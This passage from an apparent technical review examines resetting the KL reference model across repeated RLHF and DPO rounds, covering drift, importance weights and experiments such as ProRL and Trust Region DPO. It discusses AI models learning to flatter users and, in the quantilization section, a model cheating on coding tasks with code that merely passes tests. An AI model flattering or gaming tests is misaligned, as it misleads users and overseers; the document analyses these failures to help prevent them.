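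*StaQ* (2025) raises the same doubt about reinforcement learning with neural networks in general. Averaging successive estimates of how good each action is should cancel their errors, provided the errors behave like uncorrelated noise. But the network from one iteration is usually the starting point for the next, and the two often learn from overlapping data. The paper gives the resulting correlations as a reason to test whether the errors cancel in practice.

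New data helps only if it reveals the old mistake. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes the reward model and the policy as two players in a game, since each trains on what the other produces. That feedback could correct an error, as when annotators see a lot of flattery and penalise it. It could also preserve the error, because a policy that almost always flatters gives annotators pairs of flattering answers to compare, which provide little evidence about whether a plain answer would have been better.

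### When the formula breaks down

The easiest assumption to relax is that every generation uses the same β. If β varies, each reward in the sum is divided by its own generation's β, so one generation at β = 0.1 adds as much to the sum as ten generations at β = 1 with the same reward. Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Separately trained reward models may have different scales, so using the same β does not guarantee equal steps.

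The effect of a given β also depends on the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates that reaching 90% correct answers takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. A generation trained with no penalty, as many reasoning models now are, has no finite term in the sum. In the exact solution, earlier rewards would only break ties between answers that the new reward scores equally. In practice, the result depends on how long training runs.

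The formula also assumes full support, meaning that π_0 gives every possible response some probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, and very rare responses can be lost similarly in a chain. For example, a plain answer that the first reference gave once in 1,000 tries comes up about once in 16,000 after the five generations of flattery. In theory, an opposite reward restores it exactly. But in a training run that samples a few dozen answers per prompt, it will almost never appear, so the new reward has nothing to reinforce and the loss may be permanent.

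The least realistic assumption is that each generation is optimised exactly. Most runs stop early, but this by itself weakens the argument only slightly, because stopping early gives a result similar to exact optimisation with a larger β.

Deviations matter more when the model cannot represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot match the ends in general, but it can always produce a correct sequence by repeating one symbol. The exact solution spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. At a β of 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. If a developer re-anchored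 to such a model, the new reference would have the same lack of variety.

A chain of inexact steps may not produce the same model as one run at β/k. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which gradient training with a fixed reference stalls for a long time, while training with repeated resets keeps improving. The order of the rewards can also matter, even though their sum is the same in any order. In the study of image hallucinations, models improved when trained on easy, then medium, then hard comparisons. When the researchers reversed the order, a measure of how often the model mentions objects not in the picture worsened from 10.0 after the first stage to 12.3 after the last. The formula is better for explaining which pressures build up in a lineage than for predicting the exact resulting model.

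### The safety argument for a fixed anchor

Some AI alignment researchers value the KL penalty regardless of how good the reward is, because they see it as a version of quantilization, an older proposal for limiting how hard a machine optimises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as a person's usual behaviour. It ranks those actions by a score and picks at random from the top 1%, say, instead of taking the best. No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If the source would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in 10,000, however wrong the score is.

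A KL penalty gives the optimal policy a similar guarantee, the ceiling of exp(1/β) for rewards of 0 and 1. For rewards anywhere between 0 and R, exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z(x) is at least 1, so

π_1(y | x) / π_0(y | x) ≤ exp( R / β )

With re-anchoring, every generation can multiply the probability by that factor again, and the bound becomes

π_k(y | x) / π_0(y | x) ≤ exp( kR / β )

If R and β are both 1 and the first reference gives a response a probability of one in a million, the first generation can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million. The limit rises to 148 in a million after five generations and about 2.2% after ten. From the fourteenth generation on, it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the probability.

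A lineage reaches these limits only if the dangerous response earns close to the maximum reward in every generation, which requires a large error shared across generations. If the errors are independent, the response's actual probability will usually be far below the limit. But quantilization was attractive because developers did not have to know where the score was wrong. If they re-anchor, they need an argument about how the errors correlate, which they did not need with a fixed anchor.

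It is unclear how much protection the fixed anchor gave in the first place. Meta used a β of 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 models. If rewards vary over a range of 1, this allows a response's probability to grow relative to the anchor by a factor of up to exp(100), or about 10 to the power of 43, in a single generation. In practice, the limit was how far training actually moved the policy. A small measured divergence is a weaker guarantee than a limit on that factor, since one nat is enough to make a one-in-a-million response about 9.5% likely. The bound also assumes that rewards have a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularisation does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, in which rare responses receive enormous undeserved scores.

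Another reply is that closeness to the reference may never have constrained a model's plans. The penalty is summed over tokens (words or parts of words), and most tokens affect only phrasing. Suppose that the reference, when asked to fix a program, cheats once in 1,000 attempts by writing code that merely passes the tests. A policy that always cheats, and writes just as the reference does when it cheats, is only 6.9 nats from the reference. A harmless change of style that adds 0.02 nats per token adds 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. The penalty would then constrain the wording more than the decision to cheat. On this view, a developer who re-anchors gives up less than the quantilization argument suggests.

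The reply is persuasive about the penalties that developers actually use, but the bound still holds. It limits the ratio for complete responses, whatever plan they carry out. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof of the Bayesian result for an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through during a task, so the same reasoning extends to long tasks. If β is large enough and the first reference almost never cheats, cheating would have to stay rare. Re-anchoring removes that limit but still keeps the text coherent, because each predecessor writes coherently too. Fluent answers from a late generation are therefore no evidence that the model still makes the choices the first one made.

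## What happens to importance weights along the chain?

Generating and labelling responses is expensive, so developers often train or test a new model on responses that an older one wrote. The older model gave those responses in different proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting a response more heavily if the new model gives it more often than the old one did. If μ is the behaviour policy, π the policy of interest and f the quantity to average, then

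E over π [ f(y) ] = E over μ [ f(y) · π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ]

The ratio π/μ is the importance weight. In the lineage from the previous section, generation 0 flatters the user 10% of the time and generation 1 does so 23.2% of the time. If flattering answers run to 200 words and plain ones to 100, a thousand answers from generation 0 would average about 110 words. A developer can estimate the average for generation 1 from the same answers by weighting each flattering one by 0.232/0.100, or 2.32, and each plain one by 0.768/0.900, or 0.85. The weighted average is 123 words, which is correct for generation 1 even though that model has not written anything.

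Uneven weights make such estimates noisier. The effective sample size is roughly the number of fresh samples that would give the same precision. When the weights average one, it equals the number of old samples divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 1.19, so 100 old samples give about the same precision as 84 fresh ones.

### Two ratios in one training run

PPO and GRPO clip an importance weight, which is the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. For a whole response, the exact weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio. This keeps the weights manageable but biases the gradient, as Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) note in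 *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*.

Fakoor and colleagues also explain that clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio past set limits, but does not pull the policy back. When a response scores better than average, training makes its tokens more likely, but raising a token's ratio above an upper limit, such as 1.2, brings no further improvement in the training objective. When a response scores worse than average, training makes its tokens less likely, but the improvement stops once a token's ratio falls below a lower limit, such as 0.8.

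The KL penalty does pull it back, and it uses a different ratio, that of the current policy to the reference. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, set out how the two are related:

π / μ = ( π / π_ref ) · ( π_ref / μ )

In the InstructGPT recipe, the reference stays at the SFT model while the behaviour policy keeps moving, so the two ratios soon differ. If one tuned predecessor supplies both the reference and the samples, π_ref/μ is 1 and the two ratios are identical. This idea predates current reasoning models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes how an older method, advantage-weighted regression, replaced the initial policy with the previous round's policy so that it could use that policy's samples. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues point out that this changes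 the training target every round, and they found that the method could be unstable.

When the same predecessor fills both roles, neither ratio refers to the first model. Clipping and the penalty then both respond to movement away from the predecessor. In the analysis by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, however, the penalty determines which policy training aims for, while clipping limits the noise that large weights would cause.

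The ratios differ again if the samples are older than the reference. Suppose a developer trains generation 5 with generation 4 as the reference, but on answers from generation 0. By the end of training, a flattering answer is 1.10 times as likely as under generation 4, but its correct importance weight is 9.43 because the answer was sampled from generation 0. Using 1.10 as the weight would leave out the change from generation 0 to generation 4.

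### From 84% to 11% in five generations

A weight relative to the first model is the product of the weights for every generation since:

π_5 / π_0 = ( π_5 / π_4 ) · ( π_4 / π_3 ) · ( π_3 / π_2 ) · ( π_2 / π_1 ) · ( π_1 / π_0 )

The table shows how this affects samples from generation 0, and compares them with samples from each generation's immediate predecessor.

| Generation | Weight of a flattering answer from generation 0 | Weight of a plain answer from generation 0 | Effective share of generation 0's samples | Effective share of the predecessor's samples |
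|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.85 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 4.51 | 0.61 | 42% | 79% |
| 3 | 6.91 | 0.34 | 21% | 81% |
| 4 | 8.58 | 0.16 | 14% | 88% |
| 5 | 9.43 | 0.06 | 11% | 94% |

No single step reduces the effective sample size by much more than a fifth, yet after five steps only 11% remains. This is lower than the 45% you get by multiplying the five percentages in the last column, because every generation shifts in the same direction and the same answers gain weight each time. By generation 5, about 100 flattering answers out of the original 1,000 carry 94% of the total weight.

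In this example, the effective share can't fall below 10%, because generation 0 already flattered 10% of the time. Real responses have no such floor. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a general upper limit of n / exp(KL) on the effective sample size, where n is the number of old samples and KL is the newer policy's divergence from the older one. At a KL of 10 nats, 22,000 old samples are equivalent to at most one new sample.

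This problem appears even within a single training run, over much shorter gaps than the one between releases. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the effective sample size for single-token weights fell below half by the eleventh step, when the average log-ratio was only −0.15 nats per token. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using samples up to ten updates old. They weighted whole responses and capped each weight at 8, but the effective sample size still collapsed. Divergence from the sampling policy then jumped, and accuracy dropped sharply. By comparison, AIML-TUDA's continuation of Olmo 3 lasted 1,850 steps. Exact weights are therefore unlikely to make one release's responses useful for training a much later one.

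### Old comparisons and a newer policy

Preference data lose value faster because each comparison contains two responses, and the weight of the pair is the product of their weights. In the flattery example, only 1% of the comparisons sampled from generation 0 are between two flattering answers. For generation 5, the figure would be 89%. If the developer reweights 100,000 old comparisons to match generation 5, the effective sample size is about 1,300.

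The old comparisons used to train the reward model therefore include few pairs of flattering answers, which are the pairs it now has to rank most often. More data of the same kind would reduce the noise, but might not make the reward model accurate for generation 5. If the reward model is too simple to capture people's preferences everywhere, training makes it most accurate on the responses that are common in its data. A reward model that could represent those preferences exactly would not have this problem, given enough data.

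Reweighting the old data to match the new policy's proportions also has a drawback. It reduces the share of comparisons between a flattering answer and a plain one from 18% to 11%, and these are the comparisons that show whether people would rather not be flattered. A developer who suspects that the lineage has drifted might want to give them more weight instead.

### A correction that needs no new labels

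Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether reweighting existing comparisons could replace collecting new ones. They divided training into stages of 100,000 samples. Between stages, they reweighted the original comparisons towards the current policy, retrained the reward model on them, and made the current policy the new KL reference. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results.

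When summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With the new method, it won 71.4% of the time after two stages and 73.6% after three, averaged over three runs. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on a chatbot task. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries. In a single longer run, the win rate rose from 74.4% after four stages to 74.9% after five, so the gains had nearly stopped.

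Much of the improvement came from moving the reference. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised the score to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. PPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the three main runs, so the 1.1-point difference between 67.5% and 68.6% is weak evidence that the reweighted reward model helped. No reported comparison includes a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have separated the effect of reweighting from that of retraining.

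The weights may also have done little because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001 to control the noise. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, show that a weight raised to a power α between 0 and 1 is, up to a constant, the exact weight for an intermediate policy proportional to π^α · μ^(1−α). This policy moves from the old policy μ at α = 0 to the new policy π at α = 1. With α at 0.001, even a pair that had become exp(100) times as likely would count only about 10% more than one whose probability had not changed. The reward model was therefore still learning from nearly the original mix of comparisons. Powers of up to 0.03 also beat PPO, with no clear trend.

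The clearest evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem in the same paper. Each action is a point in a plane, and the researchers could use the full weights. The first reward model quickly became inaccurate as the policy moved, and ordinary PPO stalled. Retraining the reward model with importance weights brought the policy close to the best possible reward in three rounds. Reweighting works when the policies overlap enough, but policies that generate long text responses rarely do.

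The method also requires the probability of every old response under the model that wrote it. A developer who pools comparisons from several generations would have to keep each checkpoint, or the probabilities it assigned, and record which model wrote which response.

### Why lost responses are hard to recover

Reweighting can change how much a response counts, but it cannot add one that is missing from the data, so drift is easier to produce than to undo. Generation 0 wrote enough flattering answers for training to find and reinforce them. But the rare plain answer from the previous section went from one in 1,000 tries to one in 16,000, so the chance of seeing it at least once in a batch of 64 fell from about 6% to 0.4%. If the developer now rewards only that answer, the model will learn nothing from most batches. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the basic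 policy gradient estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

The KL penalty is also asymmetric because it averages over the new policy's responses. If a reference gives an answer half the time and its successor almost never does, the successor's divergence is 0.69 nats. If that successor becomes the reference and gives the answer one time in a million, a later policy that again gives it half the time has a divergence of 6.2 nats. After re-anchoring, recovering the answer therefore adds about nine times as much divergence as losing it did. If the original reference had stayed in place, returning to its behaviour would have reduced the penalty.

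Some lost responses are not worth recovering, because training mostly removes bad answers if the reward is right and each round comes close to its optimum. Losing responses is harmful when the reward was wrong, or when imprecise training suppresses good answers by accident, which can happen with a fixed reference too.

### Where replacement samples can come from

A developer can try to recover a rare response from the current model by drawing more samples or sampling at a higher temperature. This needs no outside data, but it becomes impractical if the response appears only once in many thousands of tries. Ackermann and colleagues, in their 2026 work on gradient regularisation, describe collecting new comparisons on the current model's answers as effective but costly. These comparisons train the reward model on the responses that the policy now gives, but they do not bring back responses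 that it has stopped giving.

For those, the developer needs samples from another model or from people. If an earlier generation still gives the response, a saved checkpoint is enough. Meta did something similar for Llama 2 by adding the best answers from older versions to the training pool. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that standard policy optimisation methods do not draw extra samples from the base model, so a developer would have to add this step.

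If no generation gave the response often enough for it to be found by sampling, the samples have to come from human writers or an unrelated model. Supervised fine-tuning on those samples can then make the response more likely even if the current policy never produces it. The developer would also need to update the reference, because a later round of reinforcement learning anchored to the old predecessor would penalise the model for keeping what it had just relearned.

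## What do experiments with repeated RLHF rounds show?

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether to restart each round of RLHF from the SFT model or continue from the last policy. Restarting gave the best results, and continuing gave the worst. But the KL penalty was so weak that the experiment is better evidence about inherited weights than about anchors. Other researchers have repeated DPO for up to six rounds. Scores on the task they trained for levelled off after a few rounds, while answers kept getting longer, more repetitive or less varied.

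### Four rounds with a known judge

Like Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human feedback. This model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied the gold reward. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, and the instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback.

In each round, the researchers collected the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters but sometimes with 160 million, on these preferences. They then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps, testing it every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds and repeated most setups with eight random seeds. The four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one GPU, and scoring the results with the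 gold model took another 18, which helps explain why the models are so small.

Overoptimisation shrank from round to round when the policy restarted from the SFT model and the reward model learned from new comparisons. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances.

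This was true whether the new reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons, an equal sample from every round, or all of them pooled. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, the pooled set was about four times as large as the other two, and more data also reduces overoptimisation within a single round. Keeping the old reward models and averaging their scores or weights did not clearly improve on using only the newest one, at least at 70 million parameters.

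The gains slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Average scores don't show all of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round. Each reward model was apparently accurate near the answers it was trained on and less accurate once the policy's answers moved further from them.

### Three places to start a round

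The researchers then compared all three ways of starting a round.

| Start of each round | KL from the SFT model at the start of later rounds | Gold reward over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Zero | Improves every round and is the most robust in round four |
| Blend of last start and last result | High | Improves on average, but badly overoptimised seeds do not recover |
| Last policy | High | Overoptimises again in round two; the mean does not exceed zero in rounds three and four |

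Divergence from the SFT model compounded in both setups that inherited weights. The policy that simply continued training fared worst. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy concentrated its probability on fewer possible answers. Within three rounds, it had few alternatives left to reward and ran into the recovery problem that the algebra of importance weights predicts.

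Blending kept more of the SFT model in each round's starting point and did better. It improved much further with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or overtake restarting with more rounds. They also note that restarting limits how far the policy can get, because it has to relearn everything in each round.

### How much of the failure comes from re-anchoring?

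The KL coefficient β was 0.0001, so at 200 nats from the reference, where the first round's gold reward was already collapsing, the penalty reduced the reward by only 0.02. Anthropic's β in 2022 was ten times as large, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be too weak to matter.

Because Wolf and colleagues define the penalty relative to each round's starting model, the reference changed along with the starting weights. Their plots instead show KL from the SFT model, so the continued policies begin later rounds at a high value. The appendix table of PPO settings does not name a reference, so it doesn't confirm which one the code used. The choice hardly matters at such a low β, because swapping one reference for another would have changed the reward by a few hundredths of a point. The three setups therefore differed almost entirely in their starting weights.

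Isolating the anchor's effect would require two setups that both continue from the last policy's weights and use a penalty strong enough to restrain the new policy. One would measure the penalty from the SFT model and the other from the last policy. Wolf and colleagues did not run this comparison.

A stronger KL penalty might also have prevented the damage that later rounds inherited. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) studied cautious optimisation against several reward models at once. They found that adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

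The fixed length of each round also matters. A policy trained for 6,000 steps against a weak proxy often goes well past the point where the gold reward peaks, and the continued policy started its second round from where the first ended. By the end of the fourth round it had trained for 24,000 steps, while the restarted policy had trained for 6,000. A developer who stopped each round near the peak would start the next from a better model, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping to anyone who does not restart. Their result shows that an overoptimised model is hard to recover, but it is much weaker evidence that continuing from a good model does harm.

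The best setup combined restarts with pooled comparisons, so it also had an advantage in data. But Wolf and colleagues also tested a restart from the SFT model with sampled rather than pooled comparisons, which is a closer match for the continued policy. It too improved in every round, so the starting point made a difference of its own.

The choice of judge probably made refreshing the reward model look more effective than it would be in practice. One gold model labelled every comparison and graded every policy, so the labels were correct by definition. The proxies went wrong only because they were small and had limited data, and new labels could expose those errors. This setup cannot show what happens when annotators repeat the same error in every round.

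If increasing the reward model from 70 million to 160 million parameters was enough to change how well blending worked, the ranking of the three starting points may not hold for models a thousand times larger. Not all the evidence favours a fixed starting point, either. Ackermann and colleagues got better results than ordinary PPO when they kept training the same policy and moved its reference between stages.

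### When new comparisons reinforce the error

Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal outcome of repeated rounds as a stable reward model, one that stays the same when a developer optimises a policy against it and retrains it on that policy's answers. Theory guarantees steady progress towards this point only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. PPO does not meet that condition, since a slight change in reward can produce a very different policy.

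*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* describes how repeated RLHF can reinforce a reward model's errors. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while updating the policy, so it omits the policy's influence on how its answers will be scored later. The paper derives the missing term, which would reduce the policy's reward for answers that the current reward model overrates. Without that term, training pushes the policy toward those answers, and retraining the reward model on them can entrench the error.

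The researchers first tested this on an artificial problem in which the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space. The true reward had one sharp peak, and the reward model, a small neural network, learned to predict the reward from the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a reward model with more capacity made ordinary training much more reliable.

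The next experiment ran for 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each iteration, the policy generated eight answers to a prompt and was trained on the one that scored highest. The corrected version adjusted those scores using the change in the reward model's predictions between its last two versions. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, another language model rated the corrected policy's answer better 242 times, the ordinary policy's answer better 201 times, and the two answers tied 374 times. A second version did better, winning 63% of the comparisons that were not ties, but it used the true judge when choosing answers, which ordinary training could not do.

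The effect with usable information is therefore small. The setup also made the problem more likely, because the researchers retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which left it little capacity to correct itself. The mathematical argument is more general and applies equally to a fixed reference and to one that moves every round, so restoring the original anchor would not by itself remove the feedback loop.

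Restarts and pooled data do not fully remove it either. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used both for five rounds on a model whose better answers also carried an irrelevant bias. The bias grew in the early rounds. Later rounds suppressed it but also lowered answer quality somewhat.

### Accuracy levels off

In experiments with repeated DPO, each round usually continues from the last, so they resemble a lineage of releases more closely than Wolf's restarts do. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on problems with known answers. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, each new model wrote 50 answers to every training problem. The team checked these against the known answers, then used DPO to train the model to favour the correct ones. In one other version, they repeated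 supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and in another they alternated it with DPO.

The reward never changes, so this experiment matches the case where every generation pushes in the same direction. With repeated DPO, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 61.8% after the first round to a peak of 71.0%. Its accuracy also rose from 73.4% to 79.9% on general knowledge questions, from 11.6% to 15.3% on the harder mathematics problems of the MATH dataset, and from 35.2% to 37.0% on short programming tasks. Across models and methods, accuracy tended to flatten or dip slightly after four or five rounds.

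Wu and colleagues then gave the first Mistral model up to 64 tries at each problem that it had missed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so later rounds had mostly made the model more likely to choose answers that it could already find. The result is less informative for the general knowledge questions, which are multiple choice, because 64 guesses would usually include the right option anyway. The mathematics result fits the closed form well, since a tilt can raise the probability only of answers that the reference already gives.

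How often the first model was right also predicted which method worked best. When more than half of its sampled answers were correct, repeated DPO or the alternating version did best in all eight model and task combinations. When fewer were correct, repeated supervised fine-tuning did best in three of the four combinations.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found a similar plateau on a very different task, training a model to turn a language model's internal activations back into text. The training used up to six rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous round's result. The model's recovery of both the gist and the details improved a lot in the first few rounds and less in later ones.

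### Length and repetition keep growing

The same model repeated itself more within its outputs in later rounds, so the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored best on held-out data rather than the last one.

Repeated preference training can also make answers much longer. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that with plain iterative DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate and average answer length both rose quickly. By the third round, its answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. After a correction for length, its win rate was 12%, far below the uncorrected figure, so tracking only the uncorrected win rate would have hidden the problem.

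New rounds helped, but the researchers found no significant further gain from training for more than one epoch on the first round's comparisons. Each round supplies new comparisons between answers from the updated model. If the judge slightly prefers the longer answer in each pair, every round also pushes the model further towards longer answers.

*AIPO* (2024), which develops a training recipe for repeated preference optimisation on synthetic data, also identifies length exploitation as a severe problem. Wolf and colleagues could not have seen much of it, because they capped answers at 256 tokens.

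Length is easy to measure, and a developer can change the objective to control it. Adding a length penalty to iterative DPO largely prevented the growth. The average score that a 34-billion-parameter reward model gave the answers still rose, from −6.57 in the first round to −5.28 and −4.31 in the next two, so the model could improve without writing more. The penalty removes an error that every round would otherwise have shared, like the one in the flattery example, but a developer can do this only for errors that someone has noticed.

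### Variety keeps shrinking

Wu and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct word sequences, the similarity of meaning between answers, and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. Mistral's answers steadily lost variety over the rounds on all three measures. Repeated DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than repeated supervised fine-tuning did.

Some of this loss of variety is intended, since a model that gets more answers right will give fewer different wrong ones. But variety also fell among the correct answers to a given problem, and the exact solution would leave their relative frequencies unchanged. The extra loss must come from ways real training departs from the exact solution, such as learning from a limited number of samples. Small departures would matter little if each round restarted from the first model, but in Wu's experiment each round inherited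 them from the previous one.

A later round of exact DPO would not repair the damage either. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that standard DPO preserves the reference model's probability ratio between two equally good answers. If an earlier round has made one correct solution a hundred times rarer than another, it will still be a hundred times rarer at the next round's optimum. The paper proposes a modified objective that boosts correct answers more when they are rare under the reference model.

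Variety can increase over rounds if training aims for it. *Formal Disco* (2026) describes a system that generates formally verified programs and selects directly for variety. The system's measured entropy tended to rise with each round of self-improvement, although this was not preference training.

The results also depend on which kind of variety is measured. In the activation experiment, repetition grew within single outputs, but outputs for different inputs stayed distinct through every round, so a test for one kind of collapse could easily miss the other.

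### Harder problems benefit less

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other problems by training Mistral on GSM8K and testing it on algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Repeated supervised fine-tuning and the alternating version both made the model worse at these problems. Repeated DPO improved overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels.

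They conclude that DPO's improvement came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones. Their measure does not quite establish this, because it divides the gap between the easiest and hardest levels by the accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measured disparity would grow from 0.80 to 0.82, even though both improved. The widening gap does show that the benefit was uneven, which a developer deciding whether to run another round would not see from an average score.

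None of Wu's three methods goes back to the first model or its reference, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of re-anchoring from the effect of training for longer. A single long run with a fixed reference might also lose variety and favour easy problems. The exact theory suggests that such a run would at least stop at a fixed distance from the reference, provided β was large enough.

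## When does replacing the reference improve training?

With a fixed reference, a run stops improving the model at a certain distance from the reference, even if the reward is right. In the earlier example of a model that is right one time in ten, training with a β of 0.5 raises its accuracy to 45% and no further, because beyond that point the divergence penalty grows faster than the reward. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference, the penalty drops to zero and the next round reaches 86%. Another reset and round of training takes it to 98%.

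The algebra of repeated rounds implies that the developer could get the same 98% from the original reference by dividing β by three. Stalling alone is therefore a reason to weaken the penalty, but not necessarily to move the reference. The case for moving it depends on whether a series of short runs with a strong penalty reaches a better model than one long run with a weak penalty, and there is now good evidence that it sometimes does.

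### ProRL's hard resets

Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains a reasoning model for far longer than usual. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write out its reasoning. They trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards.

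Liu and colleagues kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because their starting model was already tuned and the penalty helped keep its answers varied. But they found that the penalty could increasingly dominate the loss as training went on, until the policy hardly changed.

This effect seems odd for so small a coefficient, but the formula used to estimate the divergence may explain it. The formula includes the ratio π_ref/π for each sample. If the reference gives a sample 10,000 times the probability that the policy does, that sample adds about 10,000 to the estimate and about 1 to the loss. GRPO scales its rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so this one penalty would be as large as a typical reward. Such samples probably become more common as the two models diverge.

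In a hard reset, the team copied a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory, which holds running averages of past gradients and affects the size and direction of each update. They did this when validation scores fell or stopped rising. For instance, training became unstable towards the end of the first run, and when the team extended the run without a reset, scores on Codeforces (a set of competitive programming problems) dropped sharply. After a reset, a second run with the same settings kept improving.

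That second run is the clearest evidence for resets in the recipe because little else changed, but the reference and the optimiser changed together, so it is unclear which helped. The six later runs also added more training data, a penalty for answers that never ended, more samples per problem and a longer context window. The final gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles therefore reflect the whole recipe. Some of the puzzle gain came from the model learning to put its answers between the right tags.

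### Trust Region DPO

An earlier method, from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), updated the reference on a schedule rather than in response to training problems. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues applied it to DPO and two related methods. They named the DPO version Trust Region DPO, after older optimisation methods that limit each step to a region around the current point.

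Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two ways of moving the reference. The soft update blends the policy into the reference, weight by weight, after every training step, with α as the policy's share. With α at 0.6, the original SFT model's share of the reference falls to 40% after one step and about 1% after five, so the reference follows the policy closely. The hard update keeps the reference fixed for τ steps, then replaces it with a copy of the policy. They used a τ of 512 in most of their tests on Pythia models and 32 on Llama 3.

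DPO's loss depends on how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred answer than the reference does. Once that margin is large, a pair has little influence on training. If the margin multiplied by β is 4, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.018, compared with 0.5 at the start. A hard update resets every margin to zero, so pairs the model has already learned return to their initial weight. In Bayesian terms, this counts the same evidence twice, which ought to make the model overconfident.

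Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that replacing the reference helps because it counteracts a fault in how DPO trains. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, with the rejected one falling faster, and the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data. As the margins between the answers grow, the loss surface flattens and this shift becomes hard to reverse. In a toy problem, averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both kinds of reference update reduced the probability of those sequences.

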